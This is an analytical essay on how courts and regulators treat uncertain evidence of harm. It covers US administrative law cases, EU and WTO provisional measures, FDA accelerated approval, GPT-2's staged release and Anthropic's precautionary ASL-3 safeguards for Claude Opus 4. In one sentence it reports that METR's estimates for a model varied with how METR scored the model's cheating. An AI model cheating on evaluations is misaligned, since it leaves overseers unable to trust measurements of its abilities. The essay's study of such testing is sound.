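Agencies also cite uncertainty when they want to regulate less. In 1981, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration cancelled a rule that would have required new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. Carmakers planned to install mostly automatic belts that owners could detach, and the agency said it could not be sure that enough people would leave them attached.

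In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that a federal agency had acted arbitrarily in cancelling a rule that required airbags or automatic seatbelts in new cars. All nine justices agreed that the agency should have considered requiring airbags alone. Five also rejected its reasoning about automatic belts because it had not addressed the role of inertia. People often don't bother to fasten ordinary belts, but an automatic belt stays fastened unless someone detaches it. Justice Byron White wrote that an agency may act under uncertainty but may not "merely recite the terms 'substantial uncertainty' as a justification". It has to explain what is uncertain and why that supports its choice. The Court also held that an agency must give reasons for cancelling a rule, just as it must for making one.

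Earlier the same month, the Court had been much more lenient with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Commission required its licensing boards to assume, when considering new power plants, that permanently buried nuclear waste would release no radioactivity. Nobody could check this, because no permanent burial site existed. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Court unanimously upheld the assumption. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that courts should generally be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science".

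The two decisions are compatible because the agencies treated uncertainty differently. The Commission discussed the uncertainties openly, used the assumption for a limited purpose, and deliberately overestimated other releases of radioactivity. The highway agency cited uncertainty instead of giving reasons for its decision. Courts defer to a judgement that an agency has made and explained.

An agency may also say that it cannot judge at all. In 2003, the EPA refused to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars, partly because of doubts about the science of climate change. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026) quotes the relevant section of the Clean Air Act, which covers emissions that, in the EPA administrator's judgement, contribute to air pollution "which may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". Congress adopted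 this wording in 1977, after the lead case, so that the agency would not have to wait for proof of harm.

In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Clean Air Act. The EPA could decline to regulate them only if it found that they did not contribute to climate change or gave a reasonable explanation for not deciding whether they did. Uncertainty would justify not deciding only if it was "so profound that it precludes EPA from making a reasoned judgment", and the agency would have to say so.

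The majority let the EPA suspend judgement, provided that it explained why the evidence did not allow one. Justice Antonin Scalia objected in dissent that the EPA had said nearly that, since it had quoted at length from a National Research Council report on how much remained unknown. He also saw nothing in the Act that limited the agency's reasons for postponing a judgement. An agency with many problems and few staff does need some freedom to postpone, but some doubt always remains, so an agency that could cite any doubt would never have to decide.

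### Whales and lobster traps

The D.C. Circuit returned to the subject in a case about North Atlantic right whales, which an official estimate numbered at 368. The whales get tangled in the ropes that connect lobster traps on the seabed to buoys. Under the Endangered Species Act, a federal agency that licenses a fishery must use the best scientific data available to ensure that the fishery is "not likely to jeopardize" the species. One division of the National Marine Fisheries Service licenses the lobster fishery, and another writes a scientific opinion on how the fishery affects the whales.

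The scientists could confirm only two right whale deaths or serious injuries from fishing gear in the United States from 2010 to 2018. They could not trace most entanglements to any country, and they believed that most dead whales are never found. They attributed half of the untraced and undocumented deaths to American gear and concluded that the federal lobster and Jonah crab fisheries kill about 46 right whales a decade. When the data were uncertain, they generally chose the value that implied more danger. They admitted that their model's results "very likely overestimate the likelihood of a declining population".

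Small amounts of caution can compound quickly. Suppose an agency has to estimate four unrelated quantities. For each, it picks a value pessimistic enough that the truth has only a one in four chance of being as bad or worse. The chance that all four true values are that bad is (1/4)⁴, or about 0.4%. Someone who reads only the final figure cannot tell how much of it comes from the data and how much from the caution.

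The lobstermen sued because new restrictions on their gear would cost them between $50 million and $90 million over six years. The D.C. Circuit ruled in their favour in *Maine Lobstermen's Association v. National Marine Fisheries Service* (2023). Judge Douglas Ginsburg read "likely" as "more likely than not", so the Service had to predict what would probably happen and could not rely on a projection it thought was very likely wrong. He pointed out that Congress says so when it wants precaution, as in the Clean Air Act, which requires an "adequate margin of safety" in air quality standards. He also quoted Cass Sunstein's criticism of precaution and argued, similarly, that closing a fishery can have a worst case too, in lost jobs and the poor health that often follows.

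The Service had also told the public that it had no choice about how to treat uncertainty, because a 1979 congressional report said that the law gives species the "benefit of the doubt". Ginsburg rejected this reason on the ground that half a sentence in a congressional report is not law. In court, the Service's lawyers argued instead that the Act was silent on uncertainty and so left the choice to the Service. That argument came too late, because American courts judge a decision by the reasons the agency gave when it made it.

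Ginsburg accepted that the Service might sometimes face "brute uncertainty", in which it cannot assign even rough probabilities to the outcomes. But under the Service's regulations, an effect counts only if it is "reasonably certain to occur", so he concluded that the Service must disregard an effect it has no reasoned way to predict.

The D.C. Circuit struck down the scientific opinion only as it applied to lobster and Jonah crab, and left the gear restrictions in force while the Service reconsidered them. The court did not say that attributing half of the deaths to American gear was irrational. The Service might defend that figure if it could show that it had not picked the number to favour the whales.

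### Why the two statutes lead to opposite results

Officials had different tasks in the lead and whale cases. To decide whether lead "will endanger" health, the EPA had to judge both how probable the harm was and how bad it would be. Wright considered this partly a policy judgement, which Congress had left to the agency. In the whale case, Ginsburg read "likely" as setting the same threshold however serious the harm. He also saw the Service's scientists as advisers who were there to make predictions and leave any policy choice to the division that licenses the fishery.

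Under the Act, an action "jeopardizes" a species if it appreciably reduces the species' chance of surviving, even if extinction remains unlikely. As in the benzene case, the agency has to show that the action more likely than not creates a substantial risk. The Act would protect the whales if the fishery would probably raise their chance of extinction from, say, 10% to 20%.

Ginsburg's reading of the Act is open to challenge. The Act tells agencies to "insure" that their actions are not likely to jeopardize a species. He read this as a duty to avoid actions that more likely than not will jeopardize one. The two duties differ when an agency cannot tell whether a fishery is likely to harm the whales. The agency has not found that harm is likely, but it has not insured that harm is unlikely either. The literal wording arguably puts the burden of proof on the agency that wants to license the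 fishery. The 1979 report supports this, because it says the licensing agency has to demonstrate that its action will not violate the Act.

The ruling also lets those who would face restrictions benefit from missing data. Dead whales that sink leave no evidence, and a fishery that nobody monitors will seem safer than one with observers on every boat. Ignoring an effect because nobody can predict it amounts to treating it as zero. The Service could fix part of the problem by amending its regulations, but only Congress can replace the word "likely" in the statute.

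Ginsburg was right, though, that scientists should not hide caution in their estimates. They could report a range and let someone with the authority decide how cautious to be, but under his reading of the Act, nobody has that authority.

### Who decides what the words mean

In the lead case, the judges gave "great deference" to the EPA's reading of "will endanger". From 1984, under the Supreme Court's *Chevron* decision, courts generally had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may find the agency's view persuasive, but they do not have to follow it just because the statute is ambiguous.

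The Court noted in the decision that the Administrative Procedure Act still requires judges to defer to an agency's factual findings and policy choices. Congress can also leave a matter to an agency's discretion by using words such as "appropriate". Judges then determine the limits of that discretion and check that the agency reasoned properly within them. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a case about a planned railway in Utah, the Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies about what an environmental review should cover.

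An agency must therefore persuade judges that its cautious reading of "endanger" is the best one. It is no longer enough to argue that the word is ambiguous and the reading is reasonable. If the judges agree that the statute requires only a significant risk, they will still defer to the agency on whether the risk is significant. The leaded gasoline case would probably be decided the same way today, because Wright thought the EPA's reading followed from the plain meaning of the words. But a legislature that wants an AI regulator to act before harm is proven should now say so in the statute, because the regulator cannot count on courts accepting its own reading of an unclear one.

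### The repeal of the greenhouse gas finding

In 2009, after *Massachusetts v. EPA*, the EPA made the judgement it had avoided and found that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* explains that such a finding requires the agency to find that the pollution may reasonably be expected to endanger people and that the emissions in question contribute to it. Once the EPA has found both, it must regulate.

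In August 2025, the EPA proposed to repeal the finding. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, the agency argued partly that the science was too uncertain. The agency relied on a report by five scientists whom the Department of Energy had recruited to criticise the conventional view. A federal court later ruled that the department had broken the law on open meetings, public records and balanced membership for such groups.

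The EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), published on 18 February, dropped the argument from uncertainty. It states that the administrator still has concerns about the science but that it would be "unnecessary and inappropriate" to resolve them. Guillén and Chemnick (2026) write in *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback* that the repeal "didn't attack science".

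The agency argued instead that it had never had the authority to make the finding. It read "air pollution" in this section as pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure, and said Congress would have had to authorise a policy this large in clear words. It cited *Loper Bright* because in 2009 it had relied partly on the statute's silence. If this is right, the EPA does not need to show that the uncertainty is profound, since no amount of evidence would allow it to act. However, *Massachusetts v. EPA* held that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Act. The agency replies that the decision did not require it to regulate them.

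The EPA also argued that regulating vehicles is futile. It calculated that ending all greenhouse gas emissions from American vehicles would make the world only about 0.013°C cooler by 2050, and 0.037°C cooler by 2100, than it would otherwise be. The EPA called these amounts negligible, partly because measured global temperatures varied by 0.14°C between 2016 and 2025. That comparison is weak because an effect smaller than the ordinary variation from year to year still exists, even if it is hard to detect. It is reasonable to ask whether a cooling of 0.037°C is worth the cost, but the comparison doesn't help answer that question.

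The lead companies had also wanted the court to consider one source on its own. But cars produced about 90% of the lead in American air, while American vehicles produced 4.3% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, according to the 2009 finding. The EPA can fairly argue that eliminating such a small share would do much less good. Its opponents can again cite *Massachusetts v. EPA*, in which the Court let the state sue even though regulating American cars would not by itself reverse global warming. The Court reasoned that agencies usually reduce large problems step by step.

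Seventeen health and environmental groups sued on the day the EPA published the repeal, and a coalition led by state attorneys general, including 24 states, sued in March, according to Mondaq's *Challenges To EPA's Repeal Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding*. In April, challengers asked the EPA to reconsider because it had done some of its technical analysis after the public comment period closed. In July, many of them asked the D.C. Circuit to pause the case. Menton (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*, calls their reason "beyond trivial" but quotes the motion, in which they object to "previously undisclosed methodologies, data, assumptions, and inputs". Their complaint matters if the futility argument depends on that analysis, because nobody outside the agency could check it for mistakes beforehand.

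On 5 October 2026, the court refused a request by a group of young people to suspend the repeal while their case continues (Lotshaw, 2026, *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Nix Of GHG Endangerment Finding*). The order did not settle whether the repeal is lawful. A lawyer for one environmental group said the litigation would take a few years (Nilsen, 2026, *19 years ago, the Supreme Court told EPA it could regulate climate*).

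The EPA's reason for repealing the finding affects how easily a mistake could be corrected. If the agency had repealed it because the science was too uncertain, a later administration could have restored it by citing better evidence. But the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program notes that if the courts accept that the Act does not cover climate change, future administrations could not regulate greenhouse gases under it. Only Congress could then change the result, however strong the evidence became.

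### The words and their consequences

A legislature writing an AI law has to choose among wordings like these. Suppose it creates an agency to restrict dangerous models, and the agency's best evidence is the inconclusive trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. If the law covers models that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" the public, the agency could combine the trial with other studies and point to how deadly a pandemic would be. The agency would probably lose if the law covered only models "likely" to cause such harm.

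| Case | Words of the statute | Evidence required | Result when evidence is lacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ethyl* (1976) | Emissions "will endanger" public health or welfare | A significant risk, with a rational basis in the evidence as a whole | The agency may act on suggestive evidence but not on guesses |
| Benzene case (1980) | Standards "reasonably necessary or appropriate" for safe employment | A significant risk that is more likely than not | The old limit stays |
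| *State Farm* (1983) | Standards must "meet the need for motor vehicle safety" | Reasons that connect the data to the choice | The agency may not cancel a rule just by citing uncertainty |
| *Baltimore Gas* (1983) | A "detailed statement" of environmental effects | A reasoned prediction that is open about its uncertainties | The agency may rely on an assumption it has explained |
| *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) | Pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" public health or welfare | Enough information for a reasoned judgement | The agency must explain why it cannot decide |
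| *Maine Lobstermen* (2023) | Action "not likely to jeopardize" a species | Jeopardy that is more likely than not, on the best available data | The agency must disregard the effect |

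## Provisional measures and their record

When an American agency restricts a product on weak evidence, judges mostly ask whether the statute allowed it to. Under European Union law and world trade law, a government may restrict a product before anyone has proven harm, but it is expected to review the restriction as evidence comes in. Whether this arrangement works well depends on whether governments actually carry out the reviews, and some fields have decades of results to check.

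### Antibiotics in animal feed

Farmers used to give healthy pigs and chickens small doses of antibiotics to make them grow faster. Doctors feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass the resistance on to bacteria that infect people. Virginiamycin, one of these antibiotics, was related to drugs that hospitals might need as a last resort. Denmark banned it from feed in January 1998. In July, the EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition advised that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, and that a full risk assessment would need figures on how much resistance passes from animals to people. In December, the Council of the EU, which is made up of ministers from the member states, banned virginiamycin and three other feed antibiotics anyway.

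Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, sued and lost. Segnana (2002) analyses the judgment, *Pfizer Animal Health v. Council* (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*. The EU's Court of First Instance required the EU institutions to have a risk assessment by independent experts, as thorough as the available data allowed. They did not need conclusive proof that the risk was real or serious, but they could not take a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk", meaning one based on scientifically unverified conjecture.

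The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 2821/98* (1998) reports that researchers had found bacteria resistant to virginiamycin in 22% of food from pigs and 54% of food from poultry. It also cites a Dutch farmer and his poultry, who carried resistant strains with the same genetic fingerprint, and a Danish experiment in which a resistance gene passed between bacteria in the guts of live rats. None of this evidence showed that any patient had been harmed, and Danish doctors did not yet use the related drugs. The court nevertheless let the Council protect those drugs for future patients, partly because antibiotic resistance is virtually irreversible.

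The Council applied the same reasoning to other antibiotics. Sweden had also wanted to keep its bans on several that had no close relative in human medicine, but the Council left those on the market.

Pfizer complained that the Council had overruled its own scientific committee. The court answered that the committee's job was to advise, and that its members had no democratic mandate to decide how much risk society should accept. But institutions that depart from a scientific opinion must explain why, with at least as much scientific rigor as the opinion. In the case of the Dutch farmer, for example, the Council conceded in the regulation that nobody should draw general conclusions from a single case, but treated it as a sign that more cases might follow.

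### How closely the court looked

Critics object that the court barely enforced its own requirements. The scientific committee's only comment on the rat experiment was that it added nothing new. The court decided that this comment was too brief to be a scientific opinion, and that the other committee that had discussed the experiment was not independent. By the court's own standard, the Council could then act without a proper opinion on its newest evidence only in exceptional circumstances. The court found that these existed because the institutions already knew enough from the earlier opinion, Denmark's data and Pfizer's comments. In a parallel case brought by another manufacturer, Alpharma, the court upheld the ban even though the Commission had not consulted the committee about the antibiotic in question.

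Segnana defends this limited review because politicians should decide which risks are acceptable and judges should not choose between scientists. He is right about this, but the critics have a point about the exception, because an institution that can skip its scientific committee when it already knows enough will often decide that it knows enough. The court could have required a proper opinion on the rat experiment and left the ban in force in the meantime, much as the D.C. Circuit left the lobster gear restrictions in place while the fisheries agency reconsidered them. Judges can see without training in biology that an opinion is missing, or that the Council has not answered one of the opinion's arguments.

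### Insufficient evidence and uncertain evidence

Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on health measures, a country that restricts imports to protect people, animals or plants from disease normally has to base the restriction on a risk assessment. Article 5.7 makes an exception for provisional measures, which must meet four conditions:

- The relevant scientific evidence is insufficient.
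- The country bases the measure on the pertinent information it has.
- It seeks the additional information it needs for a more objective risk assessment.
- It reviews the measure within a reasonable period of time.

The conditions are cumulative, so a country that breaks any of them loses the exception. Japan lost it in 1999. It had required separate quarantine tests for each variety of certain imported fruits, such as apples and cherries, in case a treatment that killed pests on one variety failed on another. In almost four years, it had not collected the information that would show whether varieties differed in this way. The length of a reasonable period depends on how hard the information is to get, and this information was fairly easy to get.

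Japan lost again in 2003, this time over fire blight, a bacterial disease of apple and pear trees. It accepted American apples only from disease-free orchards that had a buffer zone and were inspected several times a year. A large body of research indicated that ripe, healthy-looking apples were very unlikely to spread the disease, but Japan argued that some scientific uncertainty remained. The WTO Appellate Body, which heard appeals in trade disputes, ruled in *Japan – Apples* that uncertainty is not the same as insufficient evidence. Evidence is insufficient only if it does not allow an adequate assessment of the risk. The evidence on fire blight did allow one, despite the remaining uncertainty, so Japan could not use the exception.

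AI testers face both uncertainty and insufficient evidence. After 3,000 representative runs in which a model does nothing dangerous, they are still uncertain how often it would, but they have an upper bound, so they have assessed the risk. By contrast, METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon varied so much depending on how METR scored the model's cheating that METR trusted none of them. The evidence was insufficient for the measurement METR wanted. If uncertainty alone could justify a provisional measure, the measure could last forever, because some uncertainty always remains.

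In a later dispute about beef, the WTO had to decide whether sufficient evidence can become insufficient. The EU had long banned meat from cattle treated with growth hormones, and it lost a WTO case over the ban in 1998. In 2003, it made the ban permanent for one hormone and provisional for five others. International experts had already assessed most of these hormones, so the panel that first heard the new dispute required a "critical mass" of new evidence before the old evidence could count as insufficient. In 2008, the Appellate Body rejected this test as too strict. It ruled that new studies must cast enough doubt on the accepted science to prevent an adequate risk assessment, but do not have to overturn it. The Appellate Body did not decide whether the EU's ban met this standard, and the EU and the United States later settled the dispute with an import quota for hormone-free beef.

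Evidence about AI can go out of date in a similar way. The trial of AI help for laboratory novices used models from 2025, so even a government that accepted all of the trial's findings could lack enough evidence to assess a much stronger model.

### What makes a measure provisional

The EU described its ban on virginiamycin as an interim protective measure and told the Commission to re-examine it before the end of 2000. It had done much the same with avoparcin, another feed antibiotic, which it banned in January 1997. The Commission had to review that ban by the end of 1998, using new research on resistance and a monitoring programme that was mainly the responsibility of the companies selling such products. According to the Council of the European Union, the Commission had received no new information by December 1998, so there was "no reason for the prohibition to be reviewed". The deadline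 had achieved nothing, and the ban stayed in place. The ban may well have been right, and the EU stopped allowing any antibiotics as growth promoters in 2006.

A measure is provisional in practice only if someone can say what would end it. That requires naming an open question narrow enough for a study to answer. "Is avoparcin safe?" is too vague. A better question is whether people who live near farms that use avoparcin carry more resistant bacteria than people who live near farms that do not. The question is more useful if the regulator also says how large a difference would change its decision.

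Someone must also be required to do the research that would settle the question. A company whose product is banned has a reason to pay for that research if it expects a favourable result and the market is large enough. A company with provisional permission can only lose from the research, so it will be tempted to delay. Regulators also have a reason to delay, because nobody is likely to blame them for leaving a ban in place. It makes sense to put the duty on whoever gains from the question staying open.

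A deadline for resolving the question is useful only if something changes when it passes. The avoparcin review had a deadline, but nothing changed when no information arrived. Ending the ban automatically would have been no better, because the companies could then have got their product back by doing no research. Whether a measure should lapse or continue without an answer depends on which error is worse, as does the choice of who bears the burden of proof. A workable compromise is to let the regulator renew the measure only if it publishes fresh reasons that the company can challenge.

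Article 5.7 of the WTO's SPS Agreement requires countries that adopt provisional measures to seek more information and review the measures, but it is enforced only if another country brings a case, which can take years. AI developers have also begun to use provisional measures. In 2025, for example, Anthropic adopted safeguards for a model it could not show to be below a capability threshold. Nobody can challenge developers' measures at the WTO.

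### Cancer drugs approved early

Governments also give provisional permissions. Since 1992, the FDA has used accelerated approval to let some drugs for serious conditions onto the market before anyone has shown that they help patients live longer or better. The company has to show an effect on a surrogate endpoint, such as tumour shrinkage, that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. It must then run a confirmatory trial to test whether the benefit is real, and the FDA can withdraw approval if it isn't.

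Confirmatory trials often come late. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* reports that nearly half of the uses that gained accelerated approval from 1992 to 2020 had no completed confirmatory trial. This figure makes the programme look somewhat worse than it is, because there had been little time to complete trials for the most recent approvals. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) dealt with this problem in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*. Of the 129 accelerated approvals for cancer they found from 2013 to 2023, counting each use of a drug separately, they looked more closely at the 46 from 2013 to 2017, which they could follow for more than five years.

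| Outcome | Approvals (of 46) |
|---|---|
| Converted to regular approval | 29 (63%) |
| Withdrawn | 10 (22%) |
| Still undecided | 7 (15%) |

Only 20 of the 46 (43%) had shown a clinical benefit, meaning longer survival or better quality of life, in a confirmatory trial. So at least nine of the 29 conversions went to drugs that had not shown such a benefit.

The FDA may still have been right to approve the others early, since someone with a few months to live may reasonably want a drug that has a 43% chance of helping, even if it has unpleasant side effects. The record reflects worse on the FDA's later decisions to convert early approvals. It had approved these drugs on condition that the companies later show that they helped patients, but in many cases it accepted evidence that was easier to produce. Liu and colleagues also examined all 48 conversions in their data. The FDA based 19 on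 longer survival and 21 on progression-free survival, which is the time a patient lives before the cancer gets worse. Progression-free survival is often another surrogate, since a drug can delay a tumour's growth without making the patient live longer. In seven cases, the FDA relied on how many tumours shrank, sometimes together with how long the effect lasted. In one, it converted the approval even though the confirmatory trial had failed.

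Drugs that do not work now leave the market sooner. Over the period Liu and colleagues studied, the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 to 3.6 years, although the time to regular approval rose from 1.6 to 3.6 years. Withdrawal can still be slow if the company resists. Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, received accelerated approval in 2011. A large trial found no benefit in 2019, but the drug stayed on sale until 2023.

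*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* reports that confirmatory trials finish sooner if they start before the approval. This is unsurprising, because once a drug is on sale, patients have less reason to join a trial that might give them the older treatment, and the company is already earning money. Since the end of 2022, the FDA has been able to require that the trial be under way before it grants approval.

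The same study found that drugs with larger benefits completed their trials faster. A late result is therefore weak evidence that the result will be bad. Suppose half of the provisionally approved drugs work, and 80% of those finish their trials within four years, compared with 50% of the rest. Of every 100 drugs, 35 would still have no result after four years, and only 10 of those 35 would work. A regulator who renews a permission because "nothing has changed" overlooks that the delay is itself evidence.

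### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The record of restrictions is harder to check, because nobody runs a confirmatory trial of a product that people can no longer use. For *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts, and found 88 cases in which somebody claimed that a government had overreacted to a danger. They compared each claim with reviews by international bodies, or by national ones if there were no recent international reviews. Their list includes several hazards that came before American judges, among them PCBs, Bendectin and the mining waste in Lake Superior.

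| How Hansen and Tickner classified the case | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The danger was real | 28 | PCBs |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| There was an alarm but no regulation | 11 | Bendectin |
| Critics looked at only one of several dangers | 7 | Mining waste in Lake Superior |
| The precaution could create another danger | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

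Hansen and Tickner found four genuine false alarms among 88 cases and concluded that fear of false alarms is misplaced. But a few writers, most of them critics of regulation, supplied most of the cases, so the finding is better evidence of how reliable these critics are than of how often regulators overreact. Estimating how often regulators overreact would require a list of precautionary measures chosen without regard to whether anyone had complained about them. Even the critics probably miss many false alarms, because when a regulator keeps a harmless product off the market, the people who could defend it may never learn of it.

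The share of false alarms also depends on how cases were classified. A case counted as a false alarm only if there was "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the danger did not exist. This puts the burden of proof on whoever alleges a false alarm, so none of the 32 unsettled cases counts as one. If all of them turned out to be harmless, there would be 36 false alarms, or 41% of the list. If only the four false alarms and the 28 real dangers are compared, the share is one in eight. Hansen and Tickner asked whether the danger existed, not whether the measure was worth its cost. A very expensive ban on something slightly dangerous would not be a false alarm by their definition, though most critics of precaution would call it a mistake. They admit that other researchers might classify some cases differently, and they published the full list so that others can do so.

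Two of the four genuine false alarms did not lead to restrictions on a product. In 1971, the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it expected a plant disease to ruin the harvest again, but this did not happen. In 1976, a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of a flu virus that resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic. President Gerald Ford's experts unanimously advised him to vaccinate the whole country, but the epidemic they feared never came. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when the government suspended the programme because some of them had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease.

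One government adviser had suggested keeping the decision open by making the vaccine but storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. Some of his colleagues reportedly dismissed the idea during a break in the meeting because distributing the vaccine would take too long. Their argument was serious, because in 1957 the flu had arrived before most of the vaccine was in use, but the committee never properly debated it. Hansen and Tickner think vaccinating everyone was not obviously wrong, even in hindsight.

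The other two cases did involve restrictions. In 1977, the United States began requiring a warning on products containing saccharin because the artificial sweetener had caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later found that the mechanism in rats probably does not apply to humans. In 1968, the FDA withdrew its permission for irradiated bacon after studies suggested harm to animals, and it approved no further irradiated foods until the 1980s.

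Hansen and Tickner suggest that false alarms may do less lasting damage because regulators can catch them quickly. The swine flu false alarm was obvious once the winter passed without an epidemic, but saccharin carried a warning label until 2000. One season was not enough to find out whether saccharin causes cancer in people, so somebody had to do the research and then persuade Congress to change the law.

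### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs. The company worried that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and messages impersonating others, so it published only the smallest of four versions and promised to discuss the decision again in six months. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, and reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Some researchers had accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger for publicity, and many people now remember the episode as a false alarm.

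The release was quite well designed for a provisional measure. OpenAI had named its worries, set a date and asked outside researchers to study how people might misuse the model and whether software could recognise its output. But it did not say what it would do if the answers were unclear, and nobody could have forced it to act. It also could not control the technology for long. In August, two young researchers from Brown University published their own copy of the full model, which they said would cost about $50,000 in computing to reproduce.

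As with any precaution, the absence of harm may mean that the model was harmless or that the delay worked. People may also have misused the model without anyone noticing, since misuse of text is easy to miss. Suppose OpenAI initially put the chance that the full model was dangerous at 10%, and that a dangerous model had an even chance of causing no visible harm during a staged release. After nine months without visible harm, the probability of danger would fall to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.9), or a little over 5%, which is lower but does not rule danger out.

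The months after November provide better evidence because anyone could then download the full model. If a dangerous model had a 90% chance of causing visible harm in that time, the absence of such harm lowers the probability that GPT-2 was dangerous from about 5% to about 0.6%. GPT-2 was probably much less dangerous than OpenAI had feared. If OpenAI had never released the full model and nobody had copied it, the probability would have stayed at 10%.

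OpenAI had to decide in February, so the later outcome doesn't settle whether its caution was a mistake. If misuse would have been 19 times as bad as the delay, the error-cost formula gives a threshold of 5%, and OpenAI was right to wait if the probability of misuse was 10%. In nine out of ten such cases, the model will turn out to be harmless and the caution will look foolish. Critics can still argue that 10% was far too high given what OpenAI knew, or that the delay did more harm than the company thought, for instance by keeping researchers from checking its results.

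## How AI developers act when a dangerous capability cannot be ruled out

OpenAI had no written policy to follow when it released GPT-2 in stages. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones. Several of these policies cover cases where a developer can neither confirm nor rule out that a model has a dangerous capability.

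### The rule-out trigger

Until February 2026, Anthropic had to strengthen its safeguards if a model reached a capability threshold, and also if the company had "not yet determined" that the model was sufficiently far below one. Applying such a rule takes four steps:

1. The developer describes a dangerous ability and sets a threshold.
2. It tests the model, trying as hard to bring out the ability as a determined attacker would.
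3. It compares the result with the threshold minus a safety margin.
4. It applies the stronger safeguards unless the model is clearly below that line.

Suppose the threshold is a score of 50 on a set of laboratory-planning tasks and the margin is 15 points. The developer clears a model only if the whole confidence interval lies below 35. Under a trigger that requires proof of danger, it would add safeguards only if the whole interval lay above 50. These are the results for four invented models:

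| Model | Score and interval | Rule-out trigger | Trigger that requires proof of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 (14 to 26) | Baseline safeguards | Baseline safeguards |
| B | 40 (32 to 48) | Stronger safeguards | Baseline safeguards |
| C | 48 (39 to 57) | Stronger safeguards | Baseline safeguards |
| D | 62 (54 to 70) | Stronger safeguards | Stronger safeguards |

The triggers give different results for B and C. Nobody can tell which side of the threshold C is on. B seems to be below it, but the margin allows for the chance that the testers missed something or that the model will improve after release.

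Testers sometimes miss what a model can do. *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (dave.engineer, 2025) quotes Anthropic on a customer service benchmark whose expected answer was to refuse to change a basic economy air ticket, because the airline does not allow it. Opus 4.5 found a legitimate way round the rule by upgrading the cabin first and then changing the flights. A test that accepts only the expected answer would underrate such a model.

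Real margins are much vaguer than 15 points. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that the company dropped its sixfold buffer in October 2024 because the science of testing was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be. After that, Anthropic had to make an affirmative case that a model was "sufficiently far" from each threshold, and to decide for itself what was sufficient.

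### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic released a model under the stronger safeguards of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) for the first time. All its earlier models had needed only the baseline, ASL-2. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) defines the ASL-3 threshold as the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

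Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4 included trials of how much it helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon, questioning by experts, and tasks in virology and DNA screening. On some tasks, the model did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Some outside testers told the company that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released at the same time, improved only modestly and did not come close to the threshold.

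These tasks were only proxies for the danger. Anthropic said it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3 safeguards, but was applying them as a precaution because it could not rule out the need. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company's modelling suggested someone "might" be able to use the model to make something like COVID.

Anthropic had reasons besides the test results. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, it had decided to add protections to its next most advanced model even if it had not yet determined that the model needed them. It expected to need them soon and wanted practice in running them. This was sensible, because a developer that waits for proof of a danger before installing its first serious safeguards will have to learn to use them when the danger is already present.

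To prevent misuse, Anthropic added separate AI models, called classifiers, that checked users' requests and Opus 4's answers and blocked a narrow range of dangerous help, initially only with biological weapons. The classifiers were meant to block long, detailed assistance but not single facts that anyone can look up. Anthropic also paid outsiders to find ways around the classifiers and exempted some vetted organisations from them. To prevent theft of Opus 4's weights, the company put in place more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data could leave its systems.

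Anthropic admitted that the classifiers would sometimes block legitimate questions, and it expected the extra computing cost to be moderate. These losses are small compared with the harm from a successful biological attack, so the error-cost formula would justify accepting them even if the probability of danger were low.

### Was the question ever answered?

Anthropic said it would keep testing Opus 4 and might remove or adjust the safeguards if it concluded that the model was below the threshold. It set no date for this and did not say what result would be enough. It seems never to have announced whether Opus 4 was below the threshold.

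Later models made the question about Opus 4 less important. According to hugobowne's *Section 2*, notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic judged in 2026 that this much stronger model had probably crossed the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons. The company now promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do. Outside research did not settle the question for Opus 4 either. The trial with laboratory novices, in which Opus 4 was one of the available models, was inconclusive.

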